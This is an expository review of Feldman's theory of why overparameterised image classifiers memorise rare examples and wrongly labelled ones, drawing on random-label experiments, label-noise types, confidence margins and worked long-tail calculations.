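# Memorisation and label noise in overparameterised networks: are atypical examples the ones that get mislabelled and memorised?

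## What memorisation, label noise and the long tail mean

Neural networks that classify images learn from photographs labelled with the name of a class, such as "bird" or "truck". In any large collection, some of those labels are wrong. Modern networks typically fit nearly all the labels by the end of training, including the wrong ones, yet they still classify new photographs well. Researchers disagree about why this works and why fitting wrong labels would ever help. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that accurate prediction requires memorising rare examples, and that a learning algorithm cannot tell the useful ones from the useless. Labelling errors also fall mostly among the rare examples, so fitting them does little harm to accuracy.

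A network's training error is the share of training examples on which its prediction differs from the given label. Its test error is the same share on examples not used in training, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Interpolation means fitting every training label, right or wrong, so that training error is zero and the gap equals the test error. An overparameterised network has enough parameters (adjustable numbers) to fit any labelling of its training set. Feldman reports that training accuracy is typically 95–100%, often with test accuracy of only 50–80%.

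### The classical view and the random-label experiments

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes the usual advice before deep learning, which was to use fewer parameters than training examples. A model with more was expected to overfit, meaning that it would fit its training data exactly and then fail on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this advice. A family of models is simple if it can fit only a limited range of labellings. Given enough data, there is a high probability that every model in a simple family has a training error close to its true error rate. Practitioners with a richer family were supposed to use regularisation, which gives up some fit for simplicity. A well-regularised model should then not fit the wrong label on a mislabelled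 photograph, because doing so would add more complexity than correcting one training error justifies.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by destroying the labels. They replaced every training label with a random class, left the images and the training procedure alone, and trained standard networks on the result. They used CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes). With all regularisation switched off, they got:

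| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On ImageNet the network fitted about 1.2 million random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay, did little to prevent the fitting. With both on, training error on the random labels was still only about 9%. The one exception was AlexNet, an older architecture, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on.

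Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The construction uses *d* weights to project the examples onto a line as *n* distinct points. Each point gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that point, so the unit outputs zero for every earlier point. The first unit's output weight sets the first label, the second unit's output weight corrects the second label without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, this comes to 103,072 weights, while the CIFAR-10 network in the table had about 1.6 million.

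Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label result rules out one defence of the classical view, that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could express. If that part were simple, training error would track true error, and a network trained on random labels would have a high training error. In the experiment, training error was almost zero. They also argue from label noise. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier disagrees with a fraction *q* of fresh ones. An interpolating classifier has zero training error and a true error of at least *q*, so the gap between them is at least *q* however much data it gets. No guarantee that the gap shrinks towards zero can apply to it.

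Wrong labels are still harmful. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching the 90% expected from random guessing. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, describe the experiments as showing that networks can memorise large amounts of noise without increased test error, which overstates how well the networks generalised.

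How much damage label noise does depends on the learning method. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five methods on an artificial task with 4,096 training examples, about 15% of them wrongly labelled. All five fit the training labels almost perfectly. One stores the training set as a look-up table, which it uses only for inputs in that set, and labels new inputs by a majority vote among related examples. Its error is 0.001 above the best achievable. Copying the label of the nearest training example gives an error 0.125 above the best, because new inputs near a wrongly labelled example receive its wrong label. The possible outcomes are usually called benign (the harm vanishes as data grow), tempered (it settles at a fixed level) and catastrophic.

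Much of the theory since 2016 concerns the conditions under which interpolation is benign. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard methods that do not interpolate also reach the optimal error under these conditions. The results therefore show that interpolation can be harmless but give no reason to interpolate, which Feldman tries to provide.

### Three kinds of label noise

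Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. Researchers sort it by what the chance of an error depends on.

Under uniform noise every example has the same chance of a wrong label. A photograph of a ship is as likely to end up as "frog" as "truck", and a clear photograph is as likely to suffer as a murky one. Zhang and colleagues used noise of this kind, and most experiments that inject errors artificially do the same. (Reported rates need care. A label replaced by a random class sometimes lands on the correct one, so with ten classes a "20% corruption" leaves about 18% of labels wrong.)

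Class-dependent noise depends only on the image's true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the picture's background or angle.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual image. For example, people are more likely to mislabel a sports car if it looks like a classic car. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), which gives this example, compares instance-dependent and uniform noise on a dataset of clothing images with 35% of labels wrong. A network scored 89% on clean test images under uniform noise and 76% under instance-dependent noise. Under uniform noise it matched only 57% of its training labels, about what it would score by predicting the true classes and not fitting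 the wrong labels. Under instance-dependent noise it matched 83%, so it had fitted many of the wrong labels, which helps to explain its lower test accuracy. However, the researchers generated the instance-dependent errors from another network's uncertain predictions, and human mistakes may not follow the same pattern.

### Subpopulations and the long tail

A class such as "bird" includes pictures of different species, in close-up, in foliage and against the sky. Feldman calls each group of similar examples within a class a subpopulation. These groups need not match any category that people would name, because similarity depends on the features the learning algorithm uses. This makes the idea flexible, but it is also hard to check because nobody has a list of the subpopulations in a dataset.

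A distribution has a long tail when many rare subpopulations together hold a sizeable share of the data. Suppose the bird class has 1,000 subpopulations whose sizes follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first. The most common, perhaps a sparrow seen side-on on a branch, then makes up about 13% of all bird photographs. The 900 rarest account for at most 0.13% each, but about 31% together. A training set of 1,000 bird photographs would contain no more than 1.3 images on average from any one of those 900, and many of them would be missing. An atypical example is one from such a rare subpopulation, with few or no similar examples in the training set.

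Real image collections have this long-tailed shape. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing Long-tail Distributions of Object Subcategories*, argued that a few subcategories of an object are common and most are rare. Feldman reproduces their plots for the SUN scene dataset, which show a long tail in the number of examples per class and, within the classes "bus" and "person", in how often each pattern of visible parts occurs.

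Those plots show two sorts of rarity. A whole class may be rare, as when a wildlife collection has thousands of deer and a dozen lynxes, or a kind of image may be rare within a common class, like a bus seen from above. Balancing the classes removes only the first sort. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) shows that after the researchers equalised the classes in a set of everyday photographs, attributes such as colour, posture and lighting were still long-tailed within each class. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, so any long tail there must be within classes. Feldman's argument is mainly about this second sort of rarity.

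Here, an image is atypical if it is unusual for its true class, whatever label it carries. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, compare two images labelled "lobster", one of a real lobster lost in background clutter and one of a crab. Both look odd among the lobsters, but the crab needs its label corrected, while the cluttered lobster is a valid example worth learning from. Li and colleagues criticise existing theory, including Feldman's, for lumping the two together. If an image counted as atypical merely for looking out of place under its label, mislabelled images would be atypical almost by definition.

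### What it means to memorise a label

Researchers use "memorisation" loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions in the literature, with many papers treating the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Ketha and Ramaswamy apply it to a whole network that fits shuffled labels and then does badly on true ones. Feldman's sense is narrower and concerns one label at a time. A network has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the full dataset, but would be unlikely to predict it after training on the same dataset without that example. (The formal version is a difference between two probabilities, the memorisation score.)

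A training set might contain only one photograph of an owl in flight seen from directly below, correctly labelled "bird". A network trained with that photograph classifies it as "bird", but might well have classified it as "aeroplane" if the photograph had been left out of training. The network has memorised this label, and doing so will probably help it classify the next owl photographed from below.

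An ordinary side view of a horse might be mislabelled "deer". The training set contains thousands of similar horses with correct labels, so a network trained without this picture would predict "horse". A network that interpolates the training data predicts "deer" only because it was trained on this example. It has memorised this label too, but doing so has no benefit, and it does harm if the error spreads to similar horses.

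A network fits a typical, correctly labelled image of a horse without memorising it, because the other horse images are enough for it to predict the label. This can be true even of a wrong label. If annotators labelled most of the older-looking sports cars "classic car", a network could learn that pattern from the other images and predict the same wrong label for a similar car it had never seen.

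### The claims under examination

Feldman's explanation, and later work that leans on it, runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. People mislabel atypical examples more often than typical ones.
2. Networks memorise the labels of mislabelled examples.
3. This memorising is a by-product of memorising useful rare examples.

The claim that atypical examples are the ones that get mislabelled is about people and datasets, so it could be tested without training a network. It implies that real label noise is instance-dependent, with atypical examples mislabelled more often. Experiments with uniform noise cannot test this, because uniform noise is equally likely to affect any example. Feldman states in his introduction, without a citation, that only relatively atypical examples are mislabelled in most benchmark datasets, and Paleka and Sanyal call a similar assumption natural.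 If errors fell mainly on typical examples, fitting them would be hard to defend, because Feldman accepts that memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary and may be harmful when it has many correctly labelled neighbours.

When wrong labels are random, it is easy to show that networks memorise them. Nothing in the rest of the data helps to predict a random label, so a CIFAR-10 network trained without the example would match its label about one time in ten, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks, which were trained on such examples, matched the label every time. Whether networks also memorise human labelling errors is an open question, because those errors can follow patterns, as with the sports cars.

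The by-product claim is the hardest to pin down. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels in datasets with no useful labels, so useful rare examples cannot be what triggers memorisation in a given training run. The claim has to be about why people use training methods that fit so aggressively. Feldman and Zhang argue that practitioners, by tuning for the highest accuracy on long-tailed and mostly clean data, have ended up with algorithms that memorise whatever they are trained on. In Feldman's argument, the useful rare examples are the reason for memorisation, and noisy ones are memorised too because the algorithm cannot tell them apart. Paleka and Sanyal reverse this when they attribute to him the view that noisy labels in the tail are one of the reasons networks memorise.

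## Why rare examples have to be memorised

Feldman starts with a model in which every label is correct, and works out how much accuracy an algorithm loses by failing to fit rare examples. His explanation has to hold for correct labels before it can account for wrong ones. If memorising rare examples did not improve accuracy even in a clean dataset, their usefulness could not explain why people favour training methods that fit everything.

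### A model with correct labels

The model leaves out everything about images except how often each kind occurs. Each of the *N* subpopulations is a single point, so two examples from the same subpopulation are identical. Each point has one of *m* labels. The points have no features and no distances between them, so an algorithm can't infer one point's label from the labels of others unless it has prior knowledge of how the labels are related. In the hardest case it has none, and every label is equally likely for every point. The algorithm can then only guess the labels of points missing from its training set.

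The algorithm also lacks information about how common each subpopulation is. It may have the general shape of the distribution, for example a list of *N* frequencies that follow Zipf's law. But the model assigns each subpopulation a frequency picked at random from the list, independently of the others, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. The training set consists of *n* correctly labelled examples from the resulting distribution.

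Feldman averages the test error over all these random choices and compares it with the lowest average error that any algorithm could achieve. This optimum is above zero because even the best algorithm has to guess the labels of subpopulations that are missing from the training set. An algorithm's excess error is its average error minus this optimum.

### The cost of missing a singleton

A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. Feldman's main theorem implies that

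excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over its possible frequencies. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula averages α with these probabilities as weights (the factor *n* cancels), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once.

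The model chooses frequencies and labels independently, so a subpopulation's expected frequency, given the training set, depends only on how often it appeared there. Every subpopulation that appeared once therefore has the same expected frequency, τ₁. If the trained model gets such a point wrong, it makes a mistake every time the point comes up in testing, which adds τ₁ to its expected error. Fitting the point would have avoided this error without causing any others, because the points are unrelated. The best algorithm therefore fits every training example and picks the most likely label everywhere else, and it can do this without the list of frequencies.

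The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice or more. Singletons are the important case because an algorithm can fit them only by memorising them. If a point appears twice and one copy is removed, the algorithm can still learn the label from the other. If it appears once and there are ten equally likely labels, an algorithm trained without it will get it right with probability 0.1. If the algorithm always gets it right after training on it, its memorisation score for that example is the difference, 0.9. Feldman adds that the labels need not be random for this to hold. Even if a simple rule predicts them all, an algorithm without the computing power to find that rule still has to memorise them.

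### Why useless examples get memorised too

Suppose the bird photographs include a single duck in a knitted hat as well as the single owl seen from below. Memorising the owl will probably improve accuracy on the test set, but another duck in a hat may never appear. Because each kind has appeared exactly once, an algorithm without outside knowledge cannot predict which will appear again.

Feldman illustrates this with a distribution that has just two levels of rarity. Half the data comes from *n*/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*, and the other half from *n*²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/*n*². He calls the more common kind "atypical" and the extremely rare kind "outliers". For a training set of 1,000 examples, the numbers work out as follows:

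| | Atypical | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 184 | 500 |

An atypical subpopulation appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, which gives about 0.18*n* singletons. Almost every outlier in the training set is also a singleton, which adds another 0.5*n*. So only about 27% of the singletons are worth memorising, and τ₁ is about 0.27/*n*. For *n* = 1000, an algorithm that memorises all 684 singletons gains nothing from the 500 outliers, but one that memorises none misses the 184 useful examples from atypical subpopulations.

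With two equally likely labels, the lowest possible error here is about 34%, because 68% of the data comes from subpopulations that are missing from the training set. Guessing on all the singletons adds about 9 percentage points. Feldman's own figure, for an algorithm that fits only half of its training set, is a loss of more than 13 points. If an algorithm had the true frequency of each subpopulation, it could skip all the outliers and lose at most 1/*n*, or 0.1 points in this example. An algorithm therefore needs to memorise useless examples only because it doesn't have these frequencies.

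The same problem affects the classical advice on how closely to fit the training data. A standard bound on test error makes no assumption about frequencies, so it must hold even when every singleton is an outlier and memorising singletons is useless. Feldman points out that anyone who used such a bound to choose how many labels to memorise would memorise no singletons.

### How large the cost is

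For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses Zipf's law with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set). About 17% of the training examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally likely classes, an algorithm that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong. Its error is 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, above the optimum of about 15%. With two classes, its error is 4 points above an optimum of 8.5%.

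These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the labels of rare examples can't be predicted from the rest of the data. An owl seen from below still has feathers and wings, and a network that has learned about other birds might well recognise it. If an algorithm that did not memorise still got 60% of the singletons right, the added error in the ten-class example would fall from 7 points to about 3. The theorem gives how much each missed singleton adds to the error, but the number of misses depends on how much rare examples have in common with the rest of the data, which the model does not specify.

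The amount of data also matters. Feldman calculates the cost for algorithms whose memorisation scores never exceed 0.5, again with ten classes and Zipf's law:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one dataset combines the groups in the first two rows, limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. Feldman uses this to explain the finding that compressing a network, or training it under privacy guarantees, reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups.

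A long tail makes memorisation worthwhile only if enough of the data lies in subpopulations with frequencies around 1/*n*, so that a typical one appears about once. Having many singletons is not enough. If the 500 atypical subpopulations in the two-level example were replaced with five common ones, each making up a tenth of the data, the training set would still contain about 500 singletons, all of them outliers. Getting every one of them wrong would add only 500 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points, to an algorithm's error. Feldman proves that, in general, this added error becomes negligible if the gap in frequency between the common subpopulations and the outliers is wide enough. Zipf's law has no such gap, since it includes subpopulations of every size between the two.

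### From points to photographs

In the model, a test example can be identical to a training example. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a network's prediction on a training photograph has no direct effect on its test error. As Feldman notes, changing any trained classifier's answers on the training images alone could raise its training error from 0% to 100% and leave its test error the same. Fitting a training image therefore affects test error only if it also changes predictions on similar images.

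Feldman calls this link coupling. For a singleton, it measures how closely the model's prediction on the training example matches its prediction on a random new member of the same subpopulation. A coupling strength λ₁ of 1 means the two predictions have the same probability distribution, and lower values allow them to differ more. Each missed singleton then adds λ₁τ₁ to the error instead of τ₁, so a coupling strength of 0.5 would halve the 7-point loss in the Zipf example.

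Coupling is easy to show for an algorithm that copies the label of the nearest training example. If the members of every subpopulation are closer to each other than to anything outside it, a single labelled example determines the prediction for its whole subpopulation. The look-up table in Nikolaou's comparison, by contrast, has almost no coupling.

Feldman proves that coupling is almost complete for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided the inputs have so many dimensions that different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In his worked example, roughly *n*² dimensions are enough for *n* training examples. For 50,000 examples that would be 2.5 billion, whereas the last hidden layer of a standard image network has a few thousand units at most. The proof therefore does not cover real networks, although coupling may require far fewer dimensions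 than the proof does. Feldman argues by analogy that real networks probably have coupling too, because in their last hidden layer they behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour methods and somewhat like linear classifiers.

There is indirect evidence that he is right. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "object", then changed the labels of 30% of the cats to "object", which made about 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. None of the labels distinguished cats from other animals, so the network must have learned that grouping from the images.

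This supports the idea that fitting a label changes predictions on similar images and on little else. However, the training set contained about 5,000 cats, about 1,500 of them mislabelled, whereas a singleton has no similar training images to help the network classify it. Feldman and Zhang later ran a closer test, removing a single rare photograph and checking whether the network then failed on similar ones.

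### Labels or whole examples

A point in Feldman's model has no content, so its label is the only thing to memorise. Real examples contain much more, and some later theory suggests algorithms have to store most of it. Li and colleagues describe a theorem by Brown and colleagues about certain natural prediction tasks in which singletons make up a fixed share of the training set. On these tasks, any algorithm with close to the lowest possible error must retain almost all the information in the singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues doubt that this applies to typical datasets, in which many subpopulations have more than one example.

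*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) explains why a few more examples would reduce the need to memorise. Each feature of a rare example is only weakly related to the features of other members of its subpopulation. An algorithm that sees a single example has to use all these weak relationships, so it needs to keep nearly every feature. If it sees several, it can average out the accidental features and keep the ones that predict best.

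These results depend on what counts as memorisation. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) observes that memorising data can be unavoidable for some kinds of algorithm, but that compressing the trained model in a suitable randomised way can avoid it. Feldman's theorem claims only that the trained model must correctly label its singletons, whatever else it stores.

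### Rare groups in a Gaussian mixture

In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) give the examples features and compare two specific classifiers. Their motivating case is film reviews. Most positive reviews contain more praise than criticism, and most negative reviews do the reverse. But a few negative reviews are full of praise, such as one that describes a film's tremendous promise before calling it a monumental achievement in ineptitude.

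The three kinds of review form clusters whose centres lie along a line: common negative examples at −μ, positive examples at μ, and rare negative examples at 3μ. All the clusters are Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction. The two classes are equally common, and a share *p* of the negative examples is of the common kind.

A linear classifier separates the classes with a single straight boundary. If this boundary lies between the common negatives and the positives, the rare negatives fall on the wrong side, so the error stays at about (1 − *p*)/2 or more, however far apart the clusters are. With *p* = 0.9, that is 5%. A classifier that allows for two negative clusters can have an error arbitrarily close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart and there is enough data. In tests on artificial data with 50 dimensions and 7,000 training examples, the linear classifier's error closely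 matched the theory, and the other classifier did better than its theoretical guarantee.

This shows that a model needs enough flexibility to represent a rare group, but not that it needs to memorise examples. With *p* = 0.9, the rare cluster contributes about 350 of the 7,000 training examples. The better classifier uses all of them to learn where the cluster is, so leaving one out would hardly change its predictions. The setting resembles Feldman's only when the training set contains just one or two examples of the rare group. Bolatov and colleagues acknowledge that their more complex classifier is only as complex as the data requires, so their theory does not cover overparameterised models.

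They also ran an experiment on real film reviews, using 6,920 training sentences and a language model with 66 million parameters. They trained all of one version and only the final layer of the other, which made the second in effect a linear classifier. They then removed the examples with the highest estimated memorisation scores and retrained both versions. The linear version always had the higher error, and the gap narrowed slightly as they removed more examples, as the theory predicts. The gap eventually stopped being statistically significant, but by then the removals had also reached common examples and both versions had become much worse.

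### Combining memorised examples

In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with new examples from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can also help beyond that subpopulation, because a model may be able to combine several rare things it has memorised separately.

Their theory concerns a linear model in which each example contains a few of a very large number of features, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those features. Some features are common, while others appear only once in the training set. If the rare features are rare enough, most examples contain at most one. The weights of the common features can then be learned from the examples that have no rare ones. In an example with one rare feature, subtracting the contribution of the common features gives the weight of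 the rare one. A single example is enough for this if the model fits it exactly. The trained model can then handle two rare features together even if no training example contained both. Random errors in the training outputs cause errors in the weights, which add up, so the prediction gets worse with each rare feature in the combination.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to add three handwritten digits, each in a separate image. To create singletons, they took ten unfamiliar characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each character image appeared only once in training. Each test example contained two of these images, which never appeared together in training. They trained every network once without weight decay, so that it memorised the training data, and once with strong weight decay, which prevented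 this.

| Network | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each image separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each image separately, combines them with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each image separately, combines them with two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

This experiment comes closest to Feldman's assumptions of those described here, because no network could have guessed the arbitrary values. Weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to 0.05 at most, but multiplied the test loss of the first three networks by about 5 to 16. But the test reused the character images from the training set, so it did not check whether the networks would recognise a new drawing of the same character, which coupling requires.

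The fourth network fitted the training data almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.002, but still failed on the new combinations. Whether memorising an example helps with new ones depends on the network's architecture.

### Suppressing memorisation

A more direct way to test Feldman's explanation is to stop a network from memorising and see which examples it gets wrong. When he wrote his paper, the best evidence of this kind came from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. In results Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Carlini and colleagues found that the images that only the private models got wrong were mostly atypical or outliers. But privacy methods also add noise to training, and Feldman expected better techniques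 to recover some of the lost accuracy.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) target memorisation more specifically. They give every training image a random tag and add a small extra layer that tries to predict the tag from the network's features for that image. The layer can succeed only if these features contain details specific to the image. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the tags correctly from an ordinary network's features. They then added a penalty that trains the rest of the network to make the layer fail.

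They applied this penalty to a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few training images for some classes. The network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. We would expect this if rare examples need memorising, but ImageNet-LT has rare classes, whereas Feldman's argument is mainly about rare kinds of image within a class. A class with 79 images may also contain many similar examples, so the result is only weak evidence about singletons.

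Results on other datasets were mixed. With the full ImageNet training set, the penalty increased test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the tags in every pass through the data, which left nothing to memorise, so it seems to come from the suppression itself. It also disappeared when they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 the penalty reduced test accuracy, partly because some of the test images are near-copies of training images. The researchers suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of what it covers, and can do harm when it has enough.

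The improvement on ImageNet is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which compares algorithms with the best possible one and allows for networks that memorise wastefully. The penalty also may not act on memorisation as Feldman defines it. On CIFAR-100, the extra layer's accuracy in recalling an image's tag had a correlation of only 0.08 with the image's memorisation score. A network's features can contain enough detail to identify an image even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. Applying the penalty to the last layer only also increased memorisation in several earlier layers, so the network may have continued to memorise labels where the penalty could not detect it.

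## When fitting a possibly wrong label pays

In the model described so far, every label is correct, so fitting a training example can never do harm. When some labels are wrong, an algorithm that has seen only one example of a given kind has no similar examples against which to check that example's label. Feldman extends his model to this case and finds that fitting the label is still the best choice, as long as no other label is more likely to be true.

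### The confidence margin

In the extended model, a random process turns the true labels into observed labels, and the algorithm sees only the observed ones. An ideal algorithm could use the whole training set, and anything it knew in advance about the labels and the errors, to work out how likely each class is to be the true class of a given singleton. The confidence margin of the observed label is

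margin = max{0, P(observed label is true) − P(likeliest alternative is true)}.

Feldman's theorem is then

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected sum, over all singletons, of margin × chance that the trained model predicts a different label),

where τ₁ is again the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. Without noise every margin is 1, and this becomes the earlier result for singletons.

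Feldman's paper prints "min" in this definition where it should be "max". With "min", the margin could never be above zero, so the theorem would guarantee only that excess error is at least zero or some negative number, which is true of every algorithm. The proof works with "max". If the observed label is the most likely one, a model that predicts anything else has an excess error of at least the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely. If the observed label is not the most likely one, a model that predicts something else may have no excess error, but the excess can't be negative because no model can beat the best possible prediction.

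Suppose the only owl photographed from below is labelled "bird". Given the rest of the data, this label is 80% likely to be right, and the next most likely class is "aeroplane", at 15%. The margin is 0.65, so a model that predicts any class other than "bird" adds at least 0.65τ₁ to its expected error. If the chances were 45% for "bird" and 40% for "aeroplane", the label would more likely be wrong than right, but fitting it would still be the best choice, by a margin of 0.05.

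This is why Feldman thinks algorithms need to memorise even some wrong labels. An algorithm can't tell in advance which singleton labels are wrong. If one in ten is wrong, an algorithm that fits them all will make mistakes on a tenth of those subpopulations, while one that fits none has to guess on all of them.

The ordinary side view of a horse labelled "deer" is different, because the many similar images labelled "horse" reduce its margin to zero. A model loses nothing by not fitting the label and may do harm by fitting it. Feldman therefore accepts that interpolation may not be optimal when labels are noisy. His theorem is a reason to fit plausible labels on rare examples, but it does not show that a network should fit every label.

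### Where Feldman says the errors fall

Feldman sees the shortage of rare and atypical examples as the main obstacle to accurate prediction, and label noise as secondary. He assumes that in standard benchmarks "only relatively atypical examples are mislabeled and the noise rate is low", and infers that people have tuned learning algorithms for such datasets to memorise labels quite aggressively.

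A low noise rate means that labels in the tail are mostly right, so they are worth fitting. If the errors are also confined to atypical examples, common subpopulations contain few wrong labels, and an algorithm that fits every label does little damage there.

Benchmarks may have little label noise. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, point out that the builders of datasets such as ImageNet often left out examples on which annotators disagreed. They suggest that this may be part of why overfitting looks so harmless on these datasets. Most images that annotators disagree about are probably atypical, so this filtering may have removed errors from the tail in particular.

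Label noise makes memorising less valuable in Feldman's model, so the summary by Paleka and Sanyal gets the effect backwards when it lists noisy labels as one of the reasons networks memorise. Correcting every wrong label would raise the margins to 1 and make memorising more valuable. There would be little reason to memorise anything without the rare subpopulations, even if the noise remained.

A weaker version of their summary is easier to defend. If label errors fell mostly on common subpopulations, aggressive fitting would reduce accuracy more, and practitioners would presumably have tuned their methods to fit less. The location of the errors could therefore help explain why people can use methods that memorise without losing too much accuracy, although the benefit of memorising would still come from the correctly labelled rare examples.

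### How much noise the tail can hold

The two parts of Feldman's assumption are also in tension. For a given overall noise rate, the more the errors concentrate in the tail, the less an algorithm can rely on the labels there.

A rough calculation based on Feldman's Zipf example illustrates how much this matters. In that example, about 17% of the 50,000 training examples are singletons. If every labelling error falls on a singleton, an overall noise rate of 3% means that about 18% of singleton labels are wrong (3/17), and a rate of 9% means that about 53% are.

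With two classes, a label that is wrong 53% of the time is worse than a coin toss, so fitting singletons reduces accuracy. The break-even point is an overall mislabelling rate of 8.5%. Real datasets can exceed this. Paleka and Sanyal give a rate of about 9% for CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by paid annotators.

The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy an algorithm gains by fitting singletons instead of guessing. The singletons' subpopulations make up about 8% of new examples (0.17*n* singletons with an expected frequency of 0.47/*n* each), which limits both the gains and the losses. The ten-class figures assume that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

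| Labelling errors | Singleton labels that are wrong | Gain, two classes | Gain, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 3%, all on singletons | 18% | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 9%, spread evenly over all examples | 9% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 9%, all on singletons | 53% | −0.2 | 3.0 |

Having many classes helps because the probability that the label is wrong is split among more alternatives. In the last row, the observed label is right 47% of the time and each of the other nine classes is right only about 6% of the time. Fitting the label therefore remains the best choice until 90% of singleton labels are wrong, which corresponds to an overall noise rate of about 15%.

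This protection disappears if annotators confuse particular pairs of classes. If they mix up only cats and dogs, equally in both directions, a dataset with ten classes is no safer than one with two. If they make the mistake in only one direction, the labels are more reliable than the noise rate suggests. Suppose the tail has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and annotators label 53% of the cats "dog" but label every dog correctly. The label "dog" is then right about 65% of the time and "cat" is always right, so both are worth fitting.

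The assumption that every error falls on a singleton is extreme. If the tail also includes subpopulations with two or three training examples, it covers about 29% of the data in the Zipf example. At an overall error rate of 9%, about 31% of the tail's labels would be wrong if all the errors fell there. With enough noise, the errors can't all be in the tail. Paleka and Sanyal give an error rate of about 40% for CIFAR-100N, the relabelled version of CIFAR-100. If singletons made up 17% of the examples, they would account for less than half of those errors even if all their labels were wrong.

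Feldman's theorem assumes that label errors depend only on the true label, so the chance of a wrong label is the same however common the subpopulation is. If rarer examples are mislabelled more often, that favours Feldman's argument, because the singletons worth fitting come from the less rare subpopulations and so have more reliable labels.

In his two-level example with 1,000 training examples, the expected singletons were 184 atypical examples and 500 outliers. If there are two classes, and 10% of the atypical examples and 70% of the outliers have wrong labels, then 54% of the singleton labels are wrong. Fitting all of them still beats guessing by about 7.4 percentage points, because the atypical subpopulations are a thousand times more common in new data than the outliers. Whether fitting helps therefore depends on how often labels are wrong in subpopulations that are likely to appear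 again.
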